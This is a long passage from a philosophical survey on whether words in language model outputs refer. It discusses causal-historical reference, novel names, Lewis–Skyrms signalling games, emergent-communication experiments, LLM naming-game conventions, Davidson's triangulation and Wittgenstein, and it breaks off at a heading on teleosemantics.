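Their argument requires that a model belong to a community of speakers. They leave open whether it does, but they offer some evidence that it does, mainly that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and even sentences about Peano. Most people would count him as a member of the community, so isolation from the world can't by itself stop a word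 from referring.

The story is a good reply to the objection from isolation. It is weaker evidence that a model belongs to the community, because Izzy is a human being and presumably has a desire to get out. A sceptic can accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that the model does, arguing that it lacks something Izzy has besides text.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself does. If someone photocopies Luke's article, the word "Peano" on the copy refers to Peano, but nobody thinks that the photocopier referred to him. Words can therefore inherit reference through a device that does not itself refer. But a model, unlike a photocopier, writes sentences that nobody has written before, so an account of inherited reference must also explain how the words in those sentences refer.

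*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that an appeal to history would explain too little even if it succeeded. The history connects a word in the output to earlier human uses and through them to a thing, but it doesn't explain what kind of internal organisation lets the inherited reference guide the model's behaviour. The photocopied "Peano" has the right history, but the photocopier has no such organisation. History might therefore be enough to fix what the words in a model's output refer to, while leaving open what its internal states are about.

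### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues that a word's history doesn't in general ground its reference. He relies on a theory of explanation on which "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?" A good answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis explains why John has paresis while José and Maryan, who don't have syphilis, do not. It wouldn't explain why John has paresis while another patient with untreated syphilis doesn't.

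By this standard, history explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, because XYZ played no part in how English speakers came to use the word. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, since every H₂O molecule contains an oxygen atom and any causal chain from the word back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen. Adding a ceremony in which someone named the liquid wouldn't rule out oxygen, because oxygen was there too.

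Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could break the tie. Perhaps everyone defers to chemists, who apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O and never to pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, so other speakers would have to defer only to their scientific use of the word. Even that use varies. A chemist who wants a warm water bath for a reaction will accept water with a normal mixture of isotopes, while a chemist studying an isotope-sensitive process may mean something stricter. Ostertag concludes that an account that leaves out speakers' beliefs and abilities can't explain how they defer to the right class of uses.

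This is a sound objection to bare causal history. It is related to the distance problem, in which a brain state varies with the light and the retinal pattern as well as with the dog. Peano's left hand was also present when his parents named him. However, the objection applies equally to a purely historical account of Luke's words, and most people agree that his words refer. Something besides causal history must have singled out the man rather than the hand, most plausibly what his parents were trying to name. If they settled the reference at the start of the chain, later speakers could inherit it, including Luke, who did nothing to distinguish Peano from his hand.

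Ostertag's argument therefore shows that history alone doesn't fix reference, but it doesn't show that the latest speaker has to supply what is missing. He bases that further claim on Kripke's condition that each speaker must intend to keep the reference the same. He accepts that models could in principle refer if they could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other people's usage.

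### Democracy, "here" and Muhammad

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think the argument covers too few words. Names and words for natural kinds lead back along the chain to a thing, such as a man or a liquid. They doubt that "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" lead back to any object or event, and suggest that these words lead back to concepts in people's minds. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" raise another difficulty, because their reference depends on who is speaking, where, and often with what intention.

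Kripke thought that people could establish "gold" as the word for whatever substance certain samples have in common. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) draws on Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger to argue that people can establish words such as "money" and "point guard" from examples in much the same way, provided that the examples belong to a reasonably objective type. "Democracy" would qualify if ancient Athens and modern France have enough in common. People disagree about whether they do, but the same question arises when people use the word, so its reference is no less secure in a model's output than in a newspaper.

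The word "here" is harder for Koch's approach to explain, because speakers pass on only a rule, roughly that "here" refers to the place where the speaker is. If a model writes "the method I describe here", the word refers clearly enough to the passage it appears in. If it writes "it's raining here", the model has no clear location to apply the inherited rule to, since the computation may be running in a data centre far from the user.

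Even the reference of names is hard to determine when many people share them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of "Muhammad". Suppose that the name in a model's output refers to the dominant source of the name in the training data. There may be no dominant source, or it may be a famous boxer. In the second case, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

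Mandelkern and Linzen think that context can separate such uses without help from intentions. They cite work finding that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense, which could separate "kiwi" the fruit from "kiwi" the bird. The case of the customer with the credit score has a more direct answer. The chatbot would have received his name from his account record, so the relevant chain runs through the prompt, not the training data. Koch allows for such chains and notes that the reference a model picks up from a chat message normally lasts only for that chat.

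Baggio and Murphy also object that models process tokens, which need not be the kinds of expressions that have histories. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". But printers used to assemble words from separate metal letters, and nobody thinks this deprived the printed words of their history.

Their deeper objection is that people, not words, refer, and that people can do so only because of mental structures that models lack. They still want to check a model's claims for truth, and they point out that if "Peano" in a machine-written biography referred to nobody, readers could call the biography false only relative to their own interpretations of it. They therefore suggest that a model's text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though the model can't refer to anything. This concedes much of Mandelkern and Linzen's position, since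 a sentence that is about Peano, and is false because of where Peano taught, seems to contain a name that refers to him.

### Training in place of an intention

Kripke's condition could mean several things. If a speaker had to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, Luke would refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore consider a less demanding intention, to use a word for whatever it refers to in one's community. A child can have this intention without being able to say anything sensible about communities or reference. They leave open whether a model can have it too, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

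Koch argues that models can use names to refer without intending to preserve the names' reference. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. Someone who already knows a name usually uses it without forming any new intention about its reference, so later uses require only that the speaker doesn't intend to change the reference. A system without intentions meets this requirement automatically. An intention matters when the speaker first learns the name, because it ensures that their future use will continue other people's. Koch holds that a model's design ensures this instead. Pre-training adjusts the model until it uses words as the writers of the text used them, so the names in its output refer to what those writers used them to refer to.

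Koch seems right about the purpose of the condition, since the aardvark's owner fails it by breaking with earlier use. But matching the way people use a word can't preserve its reference unless the model also learned the word from them. "Water" has exactly the same use in English text from before 1750 and in its Twin Earth duplicate, but refers to different substances. Koch can accept this, because his model learns from the people whose reference it inherits.

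He also suggests that current models are built so that deviations like the aardvark never occur. That is too strong, because a user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is the name of her aardvark, and the chatbot will then use the name for the animal. But here a person supplies the new reference, and the model still follows her use of the name.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's description of training, arguing that a model doesn't process people's posts as meaningful sentences. On this view, the posts only supply data about which words follow which, much as a philosophy book supplies data to someone counting how often "and" occurs. The paper partly relies on ChatGPT's description of its own workings. This is weak evidence because, according to ChatGPT's quoted answers, such descriptions repeat public documentation and don't come from introspection. The comparison with counting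 also leaves out most of what training does, since training enables a model to write a new and accurate paragraph about Kant, something a tally of "and" couldn't enable.

The essay proposes that a model's outputs refer derivatively, through the intentions of its designers. It gives the example of a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to the father because he once wrote it on a form, and because the bank and its customers both intend such messages to be about particular people. Similarly, a thermostat displays a truth about the temperature without intending anything, because people designed it to do that. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. An accidental duplicate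 of the model, without designers or a history of training on human text, wouldn't say anything true.

The bank's message is a convincing case of reference without an intention directed at a particular person, though that reference depends on the form as well as on the bank's purpose. Designers who have never heard of Peano can't determine by themselves that "Peano" refers to him, so something else must connect the name with the man. Human-written text is the obvious candidate, and the essay agrees that a model's output depends on such text for its meaning. Derivative reference by design therefore seems to be a different account of how one link in Koch's chain works, more than a rival to the chain.

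The two proposals disagree about a model that has been pre-trained but not post-trained. On Koch's account, the names it uses already refer. On the other proposal, names refer only because designers wanted true answers, so it isn't clear that this model's names refer. Pre-training teaches it to predict text of all kinds, including fiction and lies, and true answers become a goal mainly in post-training.

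### Libraries, librarians and a new name

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models are cultural technologies like photocopiers and printing presses, which transmit information but can't create new content. A model would then be like a library, which passes on what authors have written, rather than a librarian, who has beliefs and can tell a visitor something that is in none of the books.

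The obvious difficulty is that models write new text. Lederman and Mahowald reply that even entirely new text may have a derivative meaning, inherited from the text people wrote. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald hold that a model's words refer because the model is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its data, without counting the model as a member of our speech communities. Roughly, a model would have produced gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish, so it is no accident that its sentences make sense.

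A different difficulty, which they call the novel reference problem, arises when a model uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose a bakery gives a language model the temperature log from its cold store. The model finds that the store warms by two degrees at 3.10 every morning. "Let's call whatever is causing this Boris," it writes, and adds that Boris is probably electrical. A week later, an engineer opens a wall and finds an old timer that switches on a heater. No plan or manual mentions the timer, and nobody has named it. If "Boris" refers to anything, it refers to the timer, and the model's guess that Boris is electrical was true.

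No earlier use of the name "Boris" leads back to the timer, so the model can't have inherited its reference as it inherited that of "Peano". But it did inherit the English words in its description, "whatever is causing this", and their meaning. The log determines what "this" refers to, so the description picks out the timer. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name this way, as Le Verrier perhaps did with "Neptune".

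But a name is more than an abbreviation for a description. Suppose that the engineer throws the timer away. The description "whatever warms the store at 3.10" no longer fits anything. Yet the bakers can truly say that Boris is in the bin, and the model can write that the temperature should stay level now that Boris has gone. Something made "Boris" a name for the timer itself and not just short for the description. In Le Verrier's case, we would explain this by his intention to name a planet. A defender of bibliotechnism can't appeal to such an intention, at least not one in the model.

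Perhaps the bakers supplied it by performing the naming themselves, when they read the model's suggestion and adopted the name. This works for their own later uses of the name, and for the model's once they have replied. It works less well for the model's first guess about Boris, which came before anyone had adopted the name. If the timer was already causing the warming, it seems odd to say that this guess was neither true nor false until the bakers read it.

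Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem would be simple to solve if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. On a view called interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis that the model has attitudes does explain why it keeps using "Boris" for the same object and drops the description when it stops fitting. They stress that, on this view, attitudes don't require consciousness or intelligence, and very simple creatures can have them.

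A defender of inheritance could also reply that the model may have inherited a naming practice along with the words. The training text contains many cases in which people named something by description and kept the name after the description failed. This practice may be what makes "Boris" a name. That would explain novel reference without giving the model an intention. But the defender would have to give up the claim that models can't create new content, because the model would have produced a name with its own referent by following a human practice.

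### Grounding that other people have done

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that people give a model's text its connection with the world, but they regard this as a limitation. They argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People have connected words with things by perceiving and handling those things, and by giving one another reasons for what they say. A model uses the text that results, but in their view inheriting this connection is not the same as possessing it.

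They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On one route, the person consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. Let h be the person's situation, including the question and what they already know. P_human(h) is the set of claims they could draw from the sources, and P_AI(h) is the set they draw from the model's output. The model is sound for h if

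P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

For example, a person who asks what photosynthesis needs could learn from the sources that it needs light, carbon dioxide and water. If a model lists only light and carbon dioxide, its answer is incomplete but sound. If it adds soil, it makes a claim that the sources don't support, which is how Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination. Their diagram also has an arrow for direct experience from people to the world, but the model's route has no such arrow. They argue that pictures and robot sensors don't provide one, because these only give the model more representations to process.

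The diagram illustrates their position but doesn't prove it, because it assigns all interpretation of the output to the user and leaves experience out of the model's route, and their opponents dispute both points. Luke has no experience of Peano either. Floridi and colleagues also allow that an encyclopaedia's writers may be connected to Paris through historical documents or membership of a community, so they need to explain why similar connections don't count for a model. They reply that members of a community commit themselves to what they say and can answer for it, whereas a model bears no responsibility for its output.

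That is a serious reason to deny that a model is a speaker, but a weaker reason to deny that "Paris" in its output refers to Paris, which Floridi and colleagues don't clearly deny. They grant that the outputs may be "grounded but not by the LLM", and that any referential relations hold derivatively. Koch could accept most of that, since he claims only that the words refer. The two accounts differ more sharply over new names. If "Boris" refers to the timer, the model has added to the grounding people have achieved, whereas Floridi and colleagues hold that models never add to this grounding and can reduce it by hallucinating.

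### When the text comes from other models

Developers now train models partly on text that other models have written, so a name may pass through several models before it reaches a new one. Koch's argument concerns human text, but it extends naturally to this case. If pre-training can pass the reference of "Peano" from people's writing to one model's output, it should also pass it from that output to a second model. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the first model belongs to a community of speakers, so their position does not settle whether the second model's word refers. Someone who accepts Kripke's condition and denies that models have intentions would say the chain broke at the first model.

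Baggio and Murphy imagine a fluent model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and think it obvious that we could learn nothing about reference from its output. Training on model-written text is different, because people's uses of "Peano" are among the causes of that text. On Floridi and colleagues' view, a second model trained on that text would presumably still draw on grounding that people had done, with the first model's hallucinations mixed in.

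Hallucinations needn't break the chain, however. Luke's only information about Peano was false, and he still referred to him. If one model invents a professorship for Peano and another learns about it from the first, both have a false belief, but it is still about Peano. The chain fails when a model invents the person. Suppose a model cites a study by "Hugh Tarrant", a chemist who doesn't exist, and later models learn the name from this citation. The name refers to nobody, however much they write about his work, because it traces back to a mistake rather than a person.

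A mixture of truth and invention is harder to judge. Suppose a model credits a real chemist, Hugh Tarrant, with a study he never wrote. Later models add more, until most text containing his name describes an imaginary career. On Kripke's picture, the name still refers to the real chemist if each model took it over from the last. On Evans's proposal, it may stop referring to him, because he is no longer the dominant source of the information associated with it. A name can change its reference without anyone intending it to, as "Madagascar" did, and a model trained on the later text could not detect the change.

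## How shared use creates new conventions of reference

A chain of inherited uses has to start somewhere. Le Verrier may have named Neptune by describing it, but the first speakers had no language in which to describe anything. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar puzzle about the idea that language rests on convention, since people would seem to need a language to agree on a convention. David Lewis answered him in *Convention* (1969) with a game in which two players can give signals a meaning without first discussing it.

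### One lantern or two

In one of Lewis's examples, from the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are setting out by land or by sea. Paul Revere can't, but he has to warn the countryside which route they are taking. The sexton can hang one lantern or two in the church tower. Both men want the warning to match the route, so each outcome is equally good or bad for both.

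| | Revere warns of a land attack | Revere warns of a sea attack |
|---|---|---|
| Troops go by land | 1 | 0 |
| Troops go by sea | 0 | 1 |

The table leaves out the lanterns because neither man cares how many hang in the tower. The sexton needs a plan that pairs each route with a signal, and Revere needs one that pairs each signal with a warning. Each has four possible plans, which makes sixteen combinations. If the routes are equally likely, two combinations always succeed, two always fail and the other twelve succeed half the time. In one of the two that always succeed, one lantern goes with land and two with sea. The other reverses them. Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems. Nothing about lanterns makes either one better, but a man who expects his partner to follow one of them does best to follow it too, which is why Lewis counted them as conventions.

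Lewis's players form expectations about each other. Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that much simpler players can reach a convention by reinforcement. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains the learning rule with urns. Applied to Boston, the sexton has an urn for each route, with one ball in it for each signal, and Revere has an urn for each signal, with one ball for each warning. Each man draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. If the warning is right, each puts his ball back and adds another of the same kind. If it is wrong, they leave the urns as they were. The chance that the sexton shows signal m when the troops take route s is

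P(m | s) = R(m | s) / Σ R(m′ | s),

where R(m | s) is the number of m balls in the urn for s, and the sum runs over both signals.

Suppose the first success comes when the troops go by land and the sexton hangs one lantern. His land urn now contains two balls for one lantern and one ball for two, and Revere's one-lantern urn contains two balls for land and one for sea. If the troops go by sea next, the men succeed using two lanterns with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but using one lantern with probability only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Their next success when the troops go by sea is therefore more likely to complete the convention than to undermine it. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that with two equally likely states this process reaches one of the two signalling systems with probability 1. With more states it can get stuck on a worse code, in which one signal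 is used for two states.

According to Skyrms, as *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarises his view, meaning emerges when play settles on one signalling system out of several. He measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probability of a state or an act. Once the convention is in place, one lantern carries

log₂ [P(land | one lantern) / P(land)] = log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

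about the route, and the same amount about Revere's warning. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) objects that a message can have different contents on this approach, depending on whether we relate it to states or to acts, and that two different signals could each carry one bit. Skyrms can answer the second point, since what a signal conveys depends on which probabilities it changes and not only on how much. The first point seems harmless here. One lantern can be a report about the troops, an instruction to Revere or both.

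Payoffs also help determine what a signal is about when correlation alone can't. If the troops march only in dry weather, one lantern correlates with dry weather as reliably as with the land route. But Revere's warning succeeds because of the route, which is a reason to say that the lantern is about the route and is false if the sexton has mistaken a herd of cattle for soldiers. The signal in Boston therefore refers to something outside the game, but in a computer simulation the "route" may be just a number that the program draws at random, and the signal can at most be about that number.

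### Robots that coin words for colours

The sexton could already tell the two routes apart, but Luc Steels, a Belgian computer scientist, wanted to build agents that also form their own categories. In 1995 he introduced the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a word for an object. In a simplified version from 2006, the speaker picks a word at random from its list of words for the object, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the hearer's list also contains the word, both agents delete all their other words for the object. Otherwise, the hearer adds the word to its list. Eventually the whole population uses the same word.

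In *The Talking Heads experiment*, Steels (2015) describes how he set up such games in the physical world. Two cameras on movable mounts faced a board with coloured shapes on it. The speaker, an agent using one camera, chose a shape, found a feature that set it apart from the others, such as its colour or position, and produced a word for that feature. The hearer, an agent using the other camera, had to find the shape. If it chose the wrong one, the speaker indicated the right one and the hearer adjusted its vocabulary.

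*The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) describes a similar game in more detail. Robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. The speaker selects one and looks for a colour category that covers it and none of the others. Each category is a region around a prototype colour, and if no category works, the program adds a new prototype. If the category has no word yet, the program makes one from syllables, such as "bolima" or "wabado". The hearer looks up the word, applies the associated category to its own camera image and points to a sample. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker selected.

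Each agent keeps a score σ for every link between a word and a category. After a game, it updates the scores as follows, where a, b and c are small positive steps:

- After a success, σ → σ + a for the link it used, and σ → σ − b for competing links.
- After a failure, σ → σ − c for the link it used.

For example, suppose every step is 0.1, and an agent's scores for the same shade of blue are 0.5 for "bolima" and 0.6 for "wabado". One success with "bolima" reverses the order, so the agent will prefer "bolima" next time. Agents use successful words more often, which makes those words more successful still. In a population of 20 agents, this feedback led to almost total success. The agents also scored their categories, which became more alike as a result. When agents sorted colours without naming them, they still learned to tell the samples apart, but their categories varied much more between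 agents.

Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved, because nobody had told the robots in the colour game which colours to distinguish or what to call them. By contrast, Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey an instruction to approach a pyramid in the next room only because its programmers had worked out what words such as "pyramid" and "big" should mean for it. A robot that learns from labelled examples also gets its labels and categories from people.

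People still wrote the script of the game and defined success as pointing to the selected sample. In a discussion printed with the paper, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what agents gain by aligning their words, and Steels answered that otherwise communication would fail. It would, but failure affects the robots only because the program lowers a score. Steels writes that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, for instance for survival or for keeping a job, but nothing like that depended on whether a robot found the blue sample.

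*Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the colour experiments, objects that colours are not typical of categories in general and that language is more than naming. It argues that language evolved because it let people acquire new categories through instruction, whereas other species must rely on trial and error. The robots never teach one another this way. Steels partly concedes the point by limiting his claim to words that perception can ground and excluding words such as "serendipity".

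The robots do better on the narrower question of reference. "Bolima" is connected to something outside the game's own records, because the hearer can succeed only by pointing to a physical sample that another robot has picked out from a different position. But success at such games doesn't always show that agents have the concepts their designers had in mind.

### Agents that could talk about noise

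*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) examines a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues designed for two neural networks. One network, the Sender, gets two photographs, perhaps of a beaver and a bayonet, with one marked as the target. It sends one of 100 symbols to the other network, the Receiver, which gets the photographs in random order and has to choose the target. Both networks get a reward if the choice is right. In a harder version, the Receiver gets photographs of a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should encourage the networks to use a symbol for beavers in general.

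The agents communicated successfully in both versions of the game. Bouchacourt and Baroni then measured how similar each agent's internal states were for different pairs of photographs. In the same-photograph version, the similarities in the Sender correlated almost perfectly with those in the Receiver (0.98). They correlated much less (0.33) with the similarities in the input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. In one case, the agents represented two similar avocados as quite different, but a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly the same.

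The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Guessing would give 50 per cent in every column of the table below.

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The noise inputs contained no objects, so the agents can't have succeeded by recognising objects. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target within a pair of noise inputs, the Sender's most likely symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs, a little like "the darker one", although nobody could identify which property the agents were comparing.

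The symbols might therefore refer to some difference between inputs, but we have no good reason to think any of them refers to beavers. A payoff narrows a signal's reference only as far as the task requires, and this task didn't require the concept of a beaver. Steels's robots had less opportunity to settle on an unintended distinction because their categories were built on colour from the start. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that agents in such experiments usually receive images through a fixed, pre-trained vision network. We can therefore learn from the results how symbols relate to that network's output, but little about how language and perception shape each other.

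### Words as a summary of many observations

Adults don't usually reward a child for pointing at the right object, so the robotics researcher Tadahiro Taniguchi studies a game without feedback, as part of a larger theory about the purpose of language. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (Taniguchi, 2024) starts from predictive coding, the theory that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. It proposes that a society does something similar through language. Its members each observe a little of the world, and they form a shared vocabulary that helps them all predict their observations. In an example from *Atom as an Agent* (2026), people looking at one apple settle on the word "apple", and each then uses it to predict their own observations of the fruit.

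The game itself comes from Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*. Two agents look at the same object from different angles. The speaker says a word, chosen at random but with better chances for words that fit its own internal state. The listener compares this word with the one it currently uses for the object, and accepts the new word with probability

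r = min(1, P(z_L | φ_L, w_S) / P(z_L | φ_L, w_L)).

Here z_L is the listener's internal state when it looks at the object, φ_L is what it has learned about which states go with which words, w_S is the speaker's word and w_L is the listener's current word. The listener always accepts a word that fits its own observation at least as well as its current word does. If the new word fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time.

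Suppose two words, "dax" and "fep", are in use. Ann's view of a fruit fits "dax" three times as well as "fep", while Ben's fits "dax" only half as well. Ann therefore proposes "dax" three times out of four. If Ben is using "fep", he switches with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. If he is using "dax", Ann proposes "fep" with probability 1/4 and he always accepts. If Ann keeps speaking and their categories stay fixed, Ben will use "dax" 60 per cent of the time, since (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/4) = 0.6. Someone who could see both their internal states would get the same figure by multiplying the evidence, 3 × 1/2, which gives odds of 3 to 2 for "dax".

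Taniguchi and colleagues proved this in general. Their game is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The agents end up using words sampled from the distribution that their combined observations support, although neither agent can inspect the other's internal states. The researchers also tested a neural-network version on images of handwritten digits and fruit. The networks only approximate the sampling that the theorem assumes, but the agents formed categories and shared names about as well as a method with access to both agents' states.

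The game assumes joint attention, which means that each agent knows which object the other is looking at. In the mathematics, both agents' observations of an object carry the same index number. The game can therefore explain how a word comes to group some objects together, but not how the agents come to attend to the same object. Whether the words refer to anything outside the game depends on where the observations come from. The words could refer to real fruit if the observations come from cameras pointed at it, but if they come from stored pictures, the words may only be about the pictures.

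*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to language models. It argues that people have encoded what they learned through their bodies in the patterns of language, and that a model trained on text reconstructs an approximation of this "collective world model". In the paper's view, such knowledge is an aggregate of many people's subjective models of the world, although it looks objective. This would explain why the relations among colour words in text resemble those among colours as people see them.

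The theory is a plausible explanation of that resemblance, though much of it is still conjecture. The theorem concerns two agents who accept words because they fit what they observe. People also accept words because a teacher or a priest uses them, and they write about things nobody has observed, such as dragons. The theory also doesn't make a text-only language model a player in the game, because the model has no observations of its own to test a new word against. It learns only from the words that the players have settled on. If its words refer to apples, they do so because people have looked at apples, and the theory then supports an account of inherited reference instead of replacing it.

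### Conventions without anything to name

Language models can also play the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a version with 24 copies of a model. At each step, two copies each chose a letter from the same set of ten. If they chose the same letter, each gained 100 points, and otherwise each lost 50. Each copy received a record of its last five encounters. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a population.

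All four models tested reached a consensus, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also converged. Some letters won more often than others, even when single copies with no history had no preference between them. Given a choice between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 picked M 51 per cent of the time at first, statistically indistinguishable from chance, but 56 per cent of the time by their third encounter. Flint Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always chose the losing letter. The share of such copies needed to overturn a consensus ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

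Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were spontaneous. When they showed the rules of the game to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. The models might have been reproducing published research from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this advice would have prevented a consensus, because different pairs first succeed with different letters and would have stuck to them. They add that a committed minority couldn't have overturned a consensus if the models had kept repeating whatever had worked. This is a good reply to the claim that the models followed a memorised strategy, though it can't rule out subtler effects of training.

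Whoever is right about that, the letters don't refer to anything. The researchers call them names, but the prompt calls them actions and mentions no object for them to name. In the lantern game, the sexton knows something that Revere needs to find out, but no player here knows anything about the world that another needs, so a player who chooses "M" isn't reporting anything. The convention resembles driving on the left, which isn't about anything and works because everyone does it. Language models can evidently form conventions, but a convention is one of reference only if the signal is connected to something else.

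### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson thought that it takes a second creature to settle what a signal is connected to, an idea he developed from "Rational Animals" (1982) onwards and called triangulation. Suppose a child says "table" whenever she sees a table. Her response also varies with the light reaching her eyes, so the distance problem arises again. Her father sees the tables too, notices that she responds to them in the same way, and responds to what she says. Causal lines run from the table to both the child and her father. Davidson argued that her word is about the table because the lines meet there, whereas the light that enters her eyes doesn't enter her father's.

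Triangulation excludes causes that are too close to the child more convincingly than causes that are too far away. The causal lines also pass through the lamp that lights the room and lead back to the carpenter who made the table. To exclude these causes, Davidson relied on the fact that people naturally find the same things similar. We group tables by what they look like and do, rather than by who made them. He thought the triangle was necessary for thought but not sufficient, because a thinker must also understand that she could be mistaken. He believed that only creatures who communicate in language understand this. Critics find this account circular, since the father seems to need thoughts about tables already to respond to the child as someone looking at a table.

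The robots in the colour game form the causal part of the triangle, because each has a camera on the same sample and responds to the other robot. A user and a language model in a typed conversation usually do not. If the user writes that there is a dog at the door, the model responds to the dog only through the user's sentence. The nearest cause that they share is the sentence, which both have in front of them, rather than the dog. By Davidson's reasoning, this suggests that they are triangulating on text. That is appropriate when the topic is itself a text, such as a poem that the user has pasted in, and "the third stanza" could then refer to the third stanza for both of them.

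With a live camera, the user can look at the dog while the model receives video of it, so the same animal causes both the user's perception and the model's input. If the user then says the animal is a fox, the model might use "fox" from then on. This seems to satisfy the causal part of Davidson's account for things on camera. To meet his further requirement, the model would also have to understand that it had been wrong, and changing a word doesn't show that it does.

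### Meaning as use

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He imagines a builder who calls out "slab" and an assistant who brings one. Wittgenstein thought that once we have described how the builder trains the assistant, how they use the slabs and what counts as bringing the wrong one, there may be nothing left to explain, so he wasn't proposing another mechanism that attaches words to things. Use in this sense includes the slabs, so it is broader than the relations among words that a language model learns from text. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite Wittgenstein as a source for their model of convention, but the letters in their model aren't used with any objects.

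Putnam's Twin Earth is a problem for this view, because "water" seems to have had the same use on both planets in 1750 but different referents. A follower of Wittgenstein can move towards externalism by counting what people drank and sailed on as part of the use, or can reject Putnam's verdict by arguing that before chemistry there was no difference in meaning to explain.

Whether a conversation with a model satisfies Wittgenstein's account depends on the activity it belongs to. A cook who asks how long to simmer lentils, follows the answer and complains when they burn is using the model's words in an ordinary human practice, but only the cook does any cooking. A model that can make bookings is more like the builder's assistant, because it also acts. If a user asks for a hotel in Paris and the model books one in Paris, Texas, the user will object, and the model can cancel the booking and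 make another. The user and the model then share a use of "Paris" that involves the city, and a mistake about it affects both the conversation and the trip. A stricter reader could say that the model shares too little of human life to take part in the practice, though Wittgenstein does not say how much is enough.

A user and a model can create a new convention. Suppose they agree that "the usual" means a seat on the 7.05 train to Paris. As in Lewis's game, the user knows what she wants, her phrase is the signal and the model's booking is the act. The phrase refers to a real train, although the convention lasts only as long as the chat or any notes the model keeps. Revere had his own reasons for wanting the signal to work, but the model gains nothing from a correct booking, unless we count the rewards for similar successes in its training.

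## Training history and the function of internal states

Teleosemantics explains the content of internal states in terms of their functions. Something can have a function without benefiting from it. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that stops has failed at that function, even though the heart gains nothing from pumping. Likewise, a language model may gain nothing from booking the right train, but if training kept some of its internal states because they led to correct bookings, those states have a function that they can perform badly.

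Supporters of teleosemantics usually take a thing's function from its history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Hearts make a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so thumping isn't a function of the heart. Wright's definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through him, but that isn't the grip's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander therefore require a process of selection. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Teleosemantics uses this gap between function and performance to explain error.

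### The frog, the fly and the pellet

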